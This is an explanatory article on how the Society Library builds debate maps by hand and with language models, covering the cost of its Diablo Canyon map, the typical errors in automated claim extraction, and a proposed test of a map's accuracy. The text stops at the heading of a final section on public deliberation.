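# The Society Library's use of large language models to automate argument mapping

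## How the Society Library maps a debate by hand

The Society Library is a small American nonprofit that collects what people have said for and against the rival answers to a public question and links these arguments in a debate map, more commonly called an argument map. Jamie Joyce founded the organisation and is its president and executive director, according to *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis*, a podcast profile from You Are Not So Smart. Its legal name is the Benjamin Franklin Society Library. Joyce wrote on the forum Hacker News, as JamieTheJoyce in *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs*, that the idea came from Franklin's autobiography, which describes the debates of his club, the Junto, as a sincere inquiry after truth.

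The Society Library runs on very little money. Cause IQ, which compiles US tax filings, reports in *Benjamin Franklin Society Library* that the organisation dates from 2014, has its address in Orlando, Florida, and in 2023 took in $189,311 and spent $47,895. It also uses its maps to make things such as searchable collections and decision models for city councils. In a 2022 interview excerpted in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* (2022), Joyce explained that a council member using a decision model casts a small vote on each argument in turn, and the model then adds up what those votes imply about, say, the economic side of the decision.

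Almost everything on record about how the Society Library maps debates by hand comes from Joyce. Her fullest account is in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076*, the rough transcript of a podcast recorded just after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. She described a procedure that starts with a broad topic and works down to single pieces of evidence.

### From a topic to its questions

The analysts prefer to start with a topic rather than a question, because a question limits in advance what counts as relevant. Asking whether nuclear power is safe, for example, excludes most of what people say about its price. The staff therefore begin with a survey, which they call a topic flyover, to find the largest subjects of dispute. For nuclear energy, these included waste, safety, economics and construction time. The analysts then gather material on each subject, break it down to find smaller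 subjects, and repeat the process for those.

The staff collect material from nearly everywhere. The 2022 interview in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* mentions books, scholarly articles, government and industry reports, documentaries, Twitter and TikTok. They don't reject an idea at this stage because its source is disreputable, since a garbled claim may be a distorted version of a true one, and they scrutinise claims later. Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show that a map about the Earth would include the flat-Earth case and the replies to it. Her best example of the value of this approach is COVID-19. The organisation's collection on the pandemic, which it never had the money to finish, already included hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin in March 2020, well before the two drugs became a national controversy. Collecting widely succeeded in this case, but it is one anecdote, and nobody has counted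 the obscure ideas that the staff collected with the same effort and that went nowhere.

Next the analysts break the material into claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can support or dispute by itself, and people seldom speak in such statements. Suppose a resident tells a hearing that a nuclear plant is too old and too close to a fault to keep running, and that the state doesn't need it anyway. That sentence contains at least four claims: the plant has reached a certain age, it stands near a fault, a plant of that age near a fault is unsafe, and the state could meet its demand without it. The resident only implied the third, but the argument depends on it. Supplying such missing steps is hard. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that works on emerging technologies, lists two such challenges in its summary of a talk Joyce gave there: getting a chain of reasoning out of natural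 language, and linking premises by their meaning.

The analysts also write the opposites of claims and build the best case for them. This is one of 22 methods the organisation uses to counter its own bias. They then group the claims by topic to see what people are arguing about, and the questions are supposed to come from these groups.

The climate collection is the organisation's main illustration of this step. The organisation's staff found about 278 subtopics in the American debate over climate change, and Joyce said that every one fitted under one of six questions: what climate change is, whether it is happening, what causes it, what its effects are, what anyone could or should do about it, and why the debate has gone on so long. All but the fifth are questions of fact.

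The six questions may not have emerged entirely from the sorting. The Society Library's *Great American Debate*, an undated fundraising page for the climate analysis, framed the debate around four questions: whether the change is happening, whether humans cause it, how serious it is, and what to do. All four have a counterpart among the six. If the page came before the sorting, as its appeal for money suggests, then the analysts started with most of the questions and the sorting added two. One addition, the question of what climate change *is*, is useful because it reveals when people use the phrase for different things, such as a catastrophe, a measured trend or a hoax, and would otherwise talk past each other. But six questions this broad would cover almost any remark about the climate, so the neat fit is weak evidence that the structure was already in the data.

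Once the analysts have a question, they use its rival answers as the positions of the map. For the question of what the COVID-19 virus was, the positions included a natural jump from animals, a laboratory leak and a deliberately released weapon. Under each position, the analysts put the arguments for and against it, and they break every argument down into claims. Each claim can have its own arguments for and against, so the analysts keep adding levels until they reach evidence or run out of time.

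### What a node holds

Each item in a map is a node. On The Jim Rutt Show, Joyce used the example of the claim that nuclear energy is the safest way to produce energy. The node for that claim can carry several wordings, from one that a nine-year-old could follow to a technical one. It also holds the quotation from which an analyst derived the claim, with a link to a copy of the source in the Internet Archive in case the original page disappears. When the analysts find the same claim in another source, they add the new quotation to the existing node. They can also add videos and images that express the claim.

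The organisation labels nodes with the work done on them, rather than marking them true or false. For instance, a label can show that the staff looked for evidence and found none, or that nobody has checked the claim yet. A reader therefore has to notice which of these is the reason a claim lacks support.

Nodes also keep a history of their revisions, according to Joyce's Substack essay *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which is the source of several of the most specific facts about the maps. The essay answers a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) carried on May 20. According to the essay, Anthropic's language model Claude rewrote it in Alexander's voice for fun. Its jokes and phrasing are therefore poor evidence of how Joyce talks, but the figures are hers in the sense that she published them under her name.

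In the essay Joyce counts more than 20 types of relation between nodes and names eight. Some invented examples show what they are for. Start with the claim that a certain plant can run safely for another twenty years:

- An engineering study that finds the reactor vessel sound *is evidence for* the claim, and an argument built on that study *supports* it.
- "Only if the owner replaces the steam generators" *qualifies* it. With nothing but "for" and "against" to choose from, an analyst would have to file this remark as an objection, although the speaker agrees with the claim.
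- The claim *presupposes* that the owner will still hold a licence.
- A record of poor maintenance *makes less probable* that the plant will run safely. Proof that the vessel has cracked beyond repair *refutes* it.
- A similar plant that failed early *is a counterexample to* the general rule that plants of this design last sixty years.

The eighth relation is the contrapositive. "If the plant closes, emissions will rise" and "if emissions do not rise, the plant has not closed" are logically equivalent, so mapmakers who record this relation need not count them as two independent reasons.

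A node can also link to many others, so the map is a graph rather than a tree. For example, the claim that a plant produces low-carbon power supports both keeping it open and keeping it open under a different owner, and the analysts need to write and source that claim only once.

It is less clear whether the maps can handle probability. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 7*, a summary of a workshop session with Joyce, reported that the group did not then build probabilities into its graph, because it wanted to gather as much relevant information as possible before anyone judged how likely a claim was. In her later essay, Joyce writes that the software can express the mathematics of a probabilistic argument. Both statements can be true if the software changed in between, or if "express" means only that a node can contain a formula. Having the map recalculate its conclusions when a reader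 changes "70% likely" to "40% likely" is harder than storing the number in a node, and the essay describes computing over the maps as work for which the organisation is still seeking grants.

### The Diablo Canyon map

The largest recorded test of the hand method is a map about Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Its two reactors were then due to close in 2024 and 2025, and a grant paid the organisation to map the single question of what should happen to the plant. Because the question was set in advance, the map shows little about how questions emerge, but it illustrates the rest of the procedure very well.

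The analysts found nine positions in a public debate that had looked like a choice between keeping the plant open and closing it. Those Joyce listed on The Jim Rutt Show included closing it on schedule, closing it at once, keeping it open, keeping it open only as a plant that makes other products besides electricity, converting it to another type of reactor, and keeping it open provided that the utility PG&E no longer runs it. Someone who holds the last position likes the plant but distrusts its operator, and a two-sided debate would leave out half of that view whichever side they joined.

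According to Joyce's essay, the map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, drawn from more than 5,000 references. The references ranged from economic impact assessments and hearings on earthquake safety to TikToks by activists. The work took roughly 8,000 hours.

Joyce has given different accounts of how finished the map is. On The Jim Rutt Show she described it as complete, the first collection the organisation had taken from start to finish and published, while those on climate and COVID-19 were not ready to show. On Hacker News, JamieTheJoyce asked readers to excuse messy and partly unprocessed data. In the essay she says that the map is unfinished and that work stopped when the grant ran out. The staff probably took the map through every step of the method without covering the whole debate. Because they stopped for lack of money, the map's size doesn't show how large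 the Diablo Canyon debate is.

The figures do allow a rough cost per item:

8,000 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 5,862 items ≈ 82 minutes per item

The time per item probably varied widely around that average. A plain claim from a news story might take a few minutes, and a contested figure in a seismic report might take a day. The hours may also include training and meetings. Even a fairly large error in the total would leave the average above an hour: 61 minutes if the true total was 6,000 hours, and 102 if it was 10,000. The map also has little more than one item per reference (5,862 items against 5,000-odd references), which makes sense if analysts spent time reading many sources that repeated claims already in the map.

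Eight thousand hours is four years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, it would cost $160,000, more than three times what the Society Library spent in 2023. The largest grant on Cause IQ's page is $50,000 from Founders Pledge, which may or may not have gone to Diablo Canyon. Spread over 8,000 hours, that grant would pay $6.25 an hour.

Diablo Canyon is only one power plant in one state, while for climate change Joyce spoke of hundreds of thousands of claims. At 82 minutes each, even 100,000 claims would take about 137,000 hours, or 68 years of one person's work. The organisation obviously didn't work on them for that long, so extracting a claim and filing it under a topic must take far less time than the average. The slow part comes afterwards, when someone has to trace the claim to the data and link what they find. Joyce said the climate collection still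 lacked this work.

A finished map would also go out of date. In August 2026 KALW's *The future of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026) put the plant's share of California's electricity at about 9%. The closing dates the analysts had used to organise their positions had passed, and the dispute was now over Governor Gavin Newsom's decision not to extend the plant's life beyond 2030, with supporters of nuclear power pointing to the electricity demand of AI data centres. The position "Close on schedule" therefore no longer means what it did when the analysts wrote it. To update the map by hand, someone would have to revisit the positions and much of the material beneath them, at roughly the same rate per item and with no grant to pay for it. Joyce had already asked on The Jim Rutt Show whether software could take in the sources, break them up and structure the claims, and leave her analysts a list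 of the research still to do.

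## Which steps have been given to language models

Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show, apparently in December 2022, that a volunteer had been writing prompts to make a language model carry out different parts of the method, and that the model did this "extremely well". This was her impression, and she didn't say which parts the model carried out, how many examples the volunteer tried or who judged the results.

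Joining the parts seemed harder to Joyce. A chatbot takes a prompt and returns an answer, while a debate map consists of thousands of small items that have to fit together. Each item must also be traceable to its quotation and source. Her idea was to set up smaller models, each with the right inputs and prompt for one job, and have them build the map piece by piece. She may have meant separately trained models, or one large model with a different prompt for each job. An organisation this small would probably choose the second, because prompting is far cheaper than training.

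She was most impressed by how well the models linked premises to a conclusion, which she said people find difficult. Yet Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field*, the summary of her July 2023 talk, lists this step among the challenges. Both can be true, because a model can easily write a plausible chain from a premise to a conclusion, but a mapmaker needs the chain the original speaker had in mind, even if it was worse.

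### From prompts to research agents

The Society Library announced on March 31, 2023 that it was mapping the arguments over AI safety, its first map of this period. In June, a fan of the project passed on its request for material to the forum LessWrong. Filmer (2023), in *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map*, asked experts for relevant papers, articles, group chats and positions. People in a young field work out many of their arguments in private conversation, so a map without the chats would miss some of them, but readers can't follow a link to a private chat to check a quotation.

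The organisation was also running a hackathon on using AI to curate, map and communicate knowledge. It met on Tuesday nights at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, in San Francisco. The Foresight Institute held a two-day workshop there in July, where Joyce presented the AI safety map as a way to accumulate knowledge and bring new researchers up to speed.

At the workshop she also joined Brendon Wong of Cosmic and Rob Luke of AE Studio in a working group on generating maps automatically from text, podcasts and video. According to Foresight Institute's summary, the group had a proof of concept and staff who could start work. It expected people to use the maps for decision-making, reference, prediction markets and improving the logical reasoning of AI systems. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) lists the project first among three winning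 proposals. The roughly sixty researchers, engineers and funders who attended could vote for the projects they found most promising. The win shows that informed people liked the plan, but not how well the proof of concept worked.

By mid-2024 the plan had received some funding, through an AI safety grant from Foresight Institute to Joyce for developing autonomous research agents and improving automated debate mapping. A research agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching, opening sources and recording what it finds. The grant was for a map of the overlap between AI safety and neurotechnology, a much narrower subject than the one the Society Library had announced the year before. Neurotechnology is among the areas that Duettmann and colleagues list for the grant programme, so the funder probably influenced the choice of subject, as had happened with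 Diablo Canyon.

In July 2024 You Are Not So Smart said Joyce was mapping debates about AI, partly by creating AI models that collect and model arguments from different points of view. In October she wrote on Hacker News, as JamieTheJoyce, that her team was now automating the creation of its graphs with language models and "agentic search tools". She linked to a page on AI alignment as a sample of the progress, but didn't say in the post which parts people still did.

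Deep Tech Week's *The Society Library*, a directory profile indexed in May 2026, lists three kinds of tool: claim collectors, fact-checking models and autonomous research agents. Its only explanation is that they process content and organise it into databases and debate maps. A claim collector presumably extracts individual claims from a source that a person or an agent has found. The role of the fact-checking models is less clear, because the Society Library doesn't mark claims true or false. They could follow that rule by finding and recording evidence without giving a verdict, which would replace some of the slowest work in the manual method. The profile also lists only one software developer, which is another reason to think that the tools run on other companies' language models.

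Joyce makes her largest claim for automation in her 2026 essay, where she writes that the organisation is now building maps ten times the size of the one for Diablo Canyon. Taken literally, that means about 58,600 items per map. At the old rate, a map that size would have taken 80,000 hours, or forty years of one person's work, so software must be doing nearly all of it. But she doesn't name the maps or give a count, and size is a poor measure of progress here because software that failed to recognise repeated claims would produce a bigger map from the same sources.

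Elsewhere in the essay, she presents the work as less complete. She calls the small public demonstration maps step-by-step tests of gathering and structuring knowledge, and describes autonomous research at scale as "the current task". She also says the organisation's mission will be over once language models can do such work reliably and auditably by themselves, so she evidently thinks they can't yet.

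These accounts say that the organisation has given AI the work of searching, collecting claims, fact-checking and, in vaguer terms, creating the graph. None of them explains how the software recognises duplicates, chooses among more than 20 types of relation or sorts arguments under positions. Those steps turn the collected claims into a map, and errors in them can go unnoticed.

### One passage, step by step

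An invented example shows what the work involves. It follows the task in general and doesn't describe the Society Library's software. A town is arguing about what to do with an old dam, and a resident tells a public hearing:

> The county told us in 2019 that the dam was sound. Now they want $40 million to fix it, which is more than it would cost to take it out. And the salmon would come back, like they did upriver.

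Someone or something has to find this passage first, which means choosing what to search for and when to stop. A search for "dam removal salmon" will mostly return pages by people who want the dam gone, and the hearing transcript may be a scanned file that no search engine has indexed. The Society Library tries to limit such bias with its own search engines, which draw on sources that lean in different political directions, as Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show. A missed source is the hardest error to see because it leaves no trace in the map. One position just seems to have few arguments in its favor, and the only way to discover the omission is to compare the map with a list of sources that someone compiled separately.

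The next job is to extract the claims. The passage contains at least five:

- In 2019 the county said that the dam was sound.
- The county now wants $40 million to repair it.
- Repairing the dam would cost more than removing it.
- Salmon would return if the dam were gone.
- Salmon returned to a place upriver.

Extracting claims from a text requires deciding how finely to divide it and how much of what the speaker implied to include. A typical mistake is to drop the attribution, so that "the county wants $40 million" becomes "the dam needs $40 million of repairs", which the resident being quoted may not believe. Another is to add "the county lied in 2019", which the resident hinted at but didn't say. A reader can catch both mistakes by comparing the node with the quotation underneath it, but can catch an omitted claim only by rereading the source.

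Each claim then needs a wording that makes sense by itself, since a reader who comes across "now they want $40 million to fix it" may not know who "they" are or what "it" is. The system has to decide how much context to restore. A good version would be "The county is asking for $40 million to repair the dam", with the dam's name and the date of the hearing. A model might easily write "County engineers estimate that repairs will cost $40 million", which reads better, but the engineers and the estimate are made up. A detail in the node that appears nowhere in the source is the sign of this error. "Upriver" is harder because the resident never named the place, and it may be best to leave the claim vague and mark it as needing research.

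Suppose the system has also found a newspaper story that puts the repairs at "up to $40 million" and a county memo that gives $40 million for earthquake repairs alone. It now has to decide which of these are the same claim. Language models are good at noticing that sentences like these are similar, but "up to" makes the figure a maximum, and "earthquake" leaves room for a much larger total. Joyce writes in her essay that a single adjective can separate two versions of a claim. A wrong merger puts a quotation under a claim that its author didn't make, which someone can discover by reading all the quotations under one node and finding that they disagree. If the system merges too little, the map fills with near-copies, each with one source, and an argument that fifty people made looks like fifty arguments.

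Labelling the relations takes more judgment. The return of salmon upriver is evidence for their return here, though not strong evidence if that stretch is colder or has no second dam below it. The county's two statements are harder to label. A model could easily label the 2019 assurance as refuting the need for repairs now, because they sound like opposites. But the dam may have decayed since then, or the inspectors may have looked harder the second time. "Refutes" is the wrong label if both nodes, read together, could be true.

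The system also has to place the claims under a position, and the resident never states one. Suppose the map has three positions: repair the dam, remove it, or leave it alone for now. The claim about cost favours removal over repair, but someone who wants to leave the dam alone could use the $40 million figure just as well. Most readers would guess that this resident wants the dam removed, and if the system files every claim under that apparent preference, it ignores which other positions the claims support. A claim that sits under one position but would support another equally well is a sign of this mistake. Because the map is a graph, the system can fix it by linking the claim to both.

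The last step is finding evidence, which for the claim about cost means the county's repair estimate and a price for removal. This requires distinguishing sources that support a claim from those that merely repeat it. An agent that searches for the $40 million figure will probably find news reports of the hearing, and may attach three of them as separate evidence even though they all trace back to the same remark. It may also attach a real estimate that covers thirty years of maintenance as well as the repairs. Neither mistake is visible on the map, where the node appears well supported. To catch them, a reader has to open the sources and trace the figure back to whoever calculated it.

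These steps depend on one another, so mistakes accumulate. If each of the seven steps went right 95% of the time and errors were independent, only about 70% of claims would get through all seven without an error (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). The 95% figure is assumed, but the calculation shows how Joyce could be right that a model did single parts of the method extremely well while an automatic map remained difficult.

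### Records that software cannot find

If the county's 2019 inspection report exists only on paper, a research agent could do everything right and still find nothing. The node would then carry the label for a claim whose evidence somebody looked for and didn't find. That label would be accurate, but it would make the resident look unreliable.

Joyce raised this problem on The Jim Rutt Show as a limit on what any language model can do for her. Some AI groups had asked her for government documents. She inferred that they didn't have them, and that a model's answer might not draw on the reports that contain the accurate information. That is a reasonable guess, although a company might also ask for documents it already has in part, to get cleaner or more complete copies. Agents that search the web have since removed some of the difficulty, because they can go through many agencies' websites faster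 than an analyst can. But they can't read a page that nobody has scanned, and a paywall may stop them.

Joyce's analysts lost a great deal of time going between the separate websites and archives of federal, state and city agencies for a single report. The Internet Archive brought her in to work on Democracy's Library, a project to put government publications into one repository that people could search and machines could read. Price (2022), in *Government Documents and Research*, reported the project's launch in October 2022.

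Joyce's team began by studying how the United States keeps its public records, using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, to examine the state of important datasets. The four-month study found that the records are hard to reach because so many governments divide the work of keeping them, according to Internet Archive's *Declaring Democracy's Library (U.S.)* (2023). The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web worked with the project on this research, and its interview with Joyce, the project's US lead, *Collect, Preserve, Democratize*, adds paywalls and inconsistent formats to the obstacles. Later in 2023, at a conference in Ottawa, Joyce and Andrea Mills of Internet Archive Canada discussed using AI to open up government documents, according to a post in Joyce's *Author Archives*. AI therefore helped prepare the records as well as map what people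 said about them.

Joyce writes in her essay that over 90% of the US government's text was undigitised when she last checked, but she gives no source and doesn't say whether the figure counts pages, documents or collections. The figure also doesn't show how much useful evidence is missing, since much of what governments file has no bearing on any current dispute. But even a far lower figure would leave large gaps, particularly for old infrastructure, whose early inspections and surveys predate the web. In June 2026 the project was still looking for partners to digitise and preserve collections, according to the Internet Archive's *Government Information Belongs to Everyone* (2026).

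The gap creates a bias in automated maps that more computing power won't remove. An agent that runs ten times as many searches will find more news stories, posts and videos about the dam, but it still won't find an inspection report. The map will grow mainly where people have already published a lot. An analyst working by hand faces the same bias, but can also call the county and ask for the file.

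A map can at least help people decide which files to ask for. Joyce writes that the key is to find the places in a debate where a document in some obscure government archive could qualify a claim. In the dam example, several arguments depend on what the inspectors saw in 2019, which is missing from the map, so their report would be worth scanning before the thousands of others in the same office.

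## How accurate the maps are and who checks them

The Society Library appears to have published no accuracy figures for the maps it builds with AI. The most useful figures would be precision, the share of items in a map that are correct, and recall, the share of claims in the sources that the map includes. It would also help to know how often two people working separately give the same item the same label. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether the software gets 80% of items right or 99%. The hand-made Diablo Canyon map has no published error rate either, so nobody can say whether the move to AI made the maps more accurate or less.

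The organisation has instead offered Joyce's own judgement. Her remark that a model did parts of the method extremely well comes from an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, which Metacast's *Currents 076* (2022) dates to December 12, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. In the same interview, she said there would most likely always be humans in the loop, meaning people who check the work or make decisions at set points in an automated process. She didn't say at which points. The term could cover someone who approves the list of positions or someone who reads every node, a job thousands of times larger.

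By the time of her essay, Joyce no longer treated the need for people as permanent, since she expects the organisation's mission to end once models can do the work reliably and auditably by themselves. Auditability is probably easier to achieve than reliability. The organisation designed its nodes to let readers trace each claim back to its source, which makes a map auditable. But someone still has to check the claims against the sources, and a map that records every source perfectly could still misstate a fifth of them.

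Joyce also pointed out on The Jim Rutt Show that people make things up too, which is a good reason to measure the accuracy of the analysts as well as the software.

### Safeguards in use and safeguards planned

Most of the known safeguards come from the manual method, and they protect against bias more than error. Joyce has publicly described only a few of the 22 methods. The practice of inverting a claim and steelmanning the result (putting it in its strongest form) comes from a CIA primer on intelligence analysis. Students learn the method similarly, by saying what they believe about some part of the climate debate and then having to research the case against it.

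The staff also have a written list of virtues, which You Are Not So Smart reproduces. They are supposed to detach themselves from their opinions and not to despise any idea or anyone who holds it. This may well make them fairer, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Inverting claims is a good way to find objections that the first search missed. But a language model asked to argue that removing a dam would *harm* the salmon will write a fluent case whether or not anyone has ever made one. If the map is supposed to hold what people have said, such an argument needs to be labeled as written by software, and there is no quotation to check it against.

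Steelmanning also makes it harder to say what an accurate node is. Suppose a resident says that the dam is "falling apart", and the node reads "The dam's spillway has deteriorated". The new wording is clearer and easier to test, but the resident never mentioned the spillway. Someone checking the node against the quotation would call it wrong, while someone looking for the best version of the complaint might approve of it. In the 2022 interview excerpted in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library*, Joyce acknowledged that staff make decisions whenever they classify, clean up or steelman a claim. Any accuracy figure would need a rule for these cases.

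The labels on nodes are more directly useful. Besides marking missing evidence and unchecked claims, they mark claims that are too vague or too large to check with the money available. Foresight Institute's profile of Joyce says that the organisation provides "fact-checked" knowledge, and the labels show readers where that isn't yet true. The organisation could also count the labels and report, for example, that staff had checked 30% of a map's claims, which would tell readers a lot and take almost no work.

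The quotation stored under each claim is the best protection against extraction errors, but it can itself be wrong. In the rough transcript of Joyce's interview, she wants a "chain of providence", where she surely meant provenance, the record that leads from a node back to its source. Software that copied the phrase exactly would reproduce the mistake.

In 2022, Joyce described two further safeguards that were then only plans. She told The Jim Rutt Show that, with more money, several people could label the same material independently. A disagreement could mean that one of them was biased, had noticed something the others missed, or was trying to corrupt the map. In the other interview she described a "twin system", in which the organisation's librarians and a group open to the public would do the same work separately. There is no sign that either has started.

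That is unfortunate, because these safeguards would produce numbers. Language models could do a version of them with little human work if two different models labeled the same claims and people reviewed the disagreements. But models trained on much the same text can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who haven't conferred.

### What researchers have measured elsewhere

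The closest outside evidence comes from argument mining, the use of computers to find claims, reasons and the relations between them in text. *LLMs for Argument Mining* (Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on more than 2,000 comments from debate websites. The comments covered six topics: abortion, gay rights, gay marriage, marijuana, Obama's presidency and the words "under God" in the US Pledge of Allegiance. For each topic, the researchers had a list of known arguments, such as "abortion is a woman's right", and labels from people who had read the comments.

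The models had to identify whether a comment used a given argument, mark the words that expressed it, and classify the comment as supporting or attacking it. The table shows three of the setups. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model further on part of the labelled data.

| Task | GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, five examples | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
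|---|---|---|---|
| Does the comment use the argument? (F1) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Which words express it? (word overlap) | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Does it support or attack? (F1) | 0.95 | 0.94 | not tested |
| The same, and is it explicit or implicit? (F1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | not tested |

The fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, did no better than GPT-4o on most of these tasks. For comparison, always giving the most common answer would score 0.44 on the first task.

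The first task closely resembles deciding whether a new passage belongs under an existing node. Guida and colleagues found that about two thirds of Gemini's errors on this task were false positives, where the model identified an argument that the comment didn't use. Among arguments against abortion, the share was 92%. In one false positive, a comment demanded that women who have abortions lose their reproductive organs, and Gemini labeled it as arguing that parents mistreat unwanted babies. In a debate map, errors like this would produce wrong mergers and make some arguments look more popular than they are.

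Gemini also did worse on long comments. This is a concern for debate maps because their sources include hearings and government reports, while a typical comment in the test was shorter than a paragraph. Software can split a long report into passages, but it may then miss that a sentence on page 3 qualifies one on page 40.

The low scores for picking out words overstate the models' errors, because a model loses points for choosing a different sentence that makes the same argument. Gemini scored about 0.9 on a measure based on meaning, though that measure tends to give high scores.

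The last two rows are the most relevant to the Society Library's more than 20 types of relation. The models were nearly perfect at telling support from attack, but scored below 0.6 when they had to choose among four labels. Some of this drop is due to the labels, since whether an attack is implicit is often subjective, and the people who labelled those comments agreed only moderately. But relations such as "qualifies" and "makes less probable" are also hard to tell apart. GPT-4o's score for support and attack also fell from 0.95 to 0.78 when the researchers added one example to the prompt. Since such a small change can have such a large effect, a mapmaker needs to measure accuracy again whenever someone edits a prompt.

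*Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much closer to a debate map. The French energy company ENGIE has used it on more than ten renewable energy projects to find out who is arguing about a wind or solar farm and what they say. For each question, the software retrieves 25 paragraphs from a database, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes one-sentence arguments linked to those paragraphs. A second model then checks whether the sources support each argument, and each argument that passes is labelled for, against or neutral.

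The researchers tested these steps separately. For retrieval, they gave the software sets of 200 paragraphs, of which about 35 were relevant. On average, about 12 of the top 20 paragraphs it returned (59%) were relevant.

The checking model's results are relevant because the Society Library says it uses fact-checking models too. On 739 examples, the checker caught 75% of the bad arguments but also rejected 55% of the good ones. Of the arguments it passed, 77% were good, compared with about 65% of all the examples, as these figures imply. Such a checker may suit a company that mainly wants to keep false statements off its screens, but a library that wants to leave no view out would lose too many good arguments.

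To test the last label, three annotators marked 350 arguments about one project. The software's average score was about 0.77, near an earlier estimate of 0.81 for people. But for arguments attributed to particular people or groups, it scored 0.94 for opponents of the project and only 0.63 for supporters. A map built this way would misfile one side's arguments much more often than the other's, even if nobody intended any bias.

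Chenene and colleagues also report that project teams judged 75% of about 200 arguments relevant or useful. That is encouraging for the software's users, but an argument that helps a developer can still misquote a resident. The teams also couldn't judge arguments the software had failed to show them.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how many errors a map built today would contain. The kinds of error are more useful, because they suggest what a reviewer should check first, namely long sources, angry language, fine distinctions between labels, and whichever side the software handles worse.

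### What it would cost to check a map

Software can now produce claims much faster than people can read them. At a hackathon on AI, a volunteer built a research agent that produced nearly 23,000 claims from 500 references, according to the Internet Archive. That is about 46 claims per reference, compared with little more than one in the Diablo Canyon map. The count alone doesn't show whether the agent divided its sources more finely, repeated itself, or collected statements that no analyst would have bothered with.

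Joyce says the organisation is building a map ten times the size of Diablo Canyon's. This example assumes that 95% of its items are correct and that a reviewer spends two minutes on each. Both figures are guesses, chosen to be easy to adjust.

58,620 items × 5% ≈ 2,900 errors

58,620 items × 2 minutes ≈ 1,950 hours

Reviewing the map at two minutes per item would take one person about a year, roughly a fortieth of the time it would take to build the map by hand. At $20 an hour, the review would cost about $39,000, which is most of what the Society Library spent in 2023. Two minutes is enough to compare a node with its quotation, but not to open the source and trace a figure back to whoever calculated it. At ten minutes per item, the review would take almost 9,800 hours.

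Checking seems to take much less work with Consult, a UK government tool that sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Consult processed over 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours on checks. That is 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. At the same rate, someone could check the large debate map in 26 hours.

The light review makes sense for Consult because officials mostly want to know the main themes and roughly how common each one is. A few hundred misfiled replies out of 50,000 would hardly change either. A debate map is different because a reader may rely on a single node out of tens of thousands.

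Readers also rely on several nodes at a time, and errors accumulate along a chain of nodes as they do across extraction steps. If five links connect a position to its evidence, each independently 95% reliable, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In practice the errors wouldn't be independent. If the software misread one engineering report, every argument that used it could be wrong, while chains elsewhere in the map were fine. More chains would then be entirely right than the formula suggests, but one position might have many faulty arguments.

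It's also optimistic to assume that reviewers catch every error. A person who has just approved nineteen correct nodes may read the twentieth less carefully. If reviewers missed one error in five, nearly 600 would remain after the 1,950 hours.

People can also defer to a machine when they are right. One of the Society Library's written virtues has the Latin motto *nec timeo nec sperno*, "I neither fear nor despise". On The Jim Rutt Show, the host read it as "I neither fear nor hope", which he said came from Google Translate. Joyce remembered "despise", but she said "hope" was probably correct and that she would check. Her memory was right, since *sperno* means "I despise" and "I hope" is *spero*. The stakes were low in that conversation, but a tired reviewer faced with a confident, wrong answer is in a similar position.

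### What a sample can show, and a test to run

A buyer doesn't need to check every node to find out how accurate a map is. Suppose someone picks 400 nodes at random, checks them, and finds 20 errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, and the usual formula gives the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

The true error rate is therefore probably between about 3% and 7%, or 1,700 to 4,200 errors in the whole map. If the 400 sampled nodes contained no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 440 errors. The size of the map makes almost no difference to these percentages. Checking the 400 nodes at two minutes each takes about 13 hours.

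The sample is much less precise for individual parts of a map. If the 400 nodes are divided evenly among nine positions, each gets about 44, and the margin of error grows to more than six points. A small position might get only a few nodes, so a buyer who cares about it should sample more of its nodes.

And no sample of nodes, however large, can reveal an omission, because a missed source leaves nothing in the map to draw. To estimate recall, a tester has to start from the sources. The whole test might go like this:

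1. Before opening the map, ask people who hold different positions for the sources they consider most important, and choose 20. Include some long documents and at least one that isn't online.
2. Have two people separately list the claims in those sources, then settle their differences and look for each claim in the map. If the map has 80 out of 100, its recall on these sources is about 80%. The margin is at least eight points, and probably more, because one missed document can account for many missed claims.
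3. Draw the 400 nodes and compare each with its quotation. Count invented details, wrong mergers and wrong relations separately, since a map with dropped qualifiers needs a different repair from one with bad links.
4. Follow 30 arguments all the way from a position to the original evidence. With links that are 95% reliable, about 23 of the 30 five-link chains should hold up.
5. Take some claims labelled as having no evidence and look for it again, this time with a phone call to the office that would have the records.

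This would take perhaps two or three weeks of work, depending mostly on the length of the 20 sources. The tester should decide in advance what counts as an error and what error rate is acceptable, and should have a second person check 100 of the same nodes without seeing the first person's answers. If the two disagree about ten of those nodes, they need a clearer definition of an error before they can tell whether the map is 95% accurate.

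## The case that AI-built maps help public deliberation

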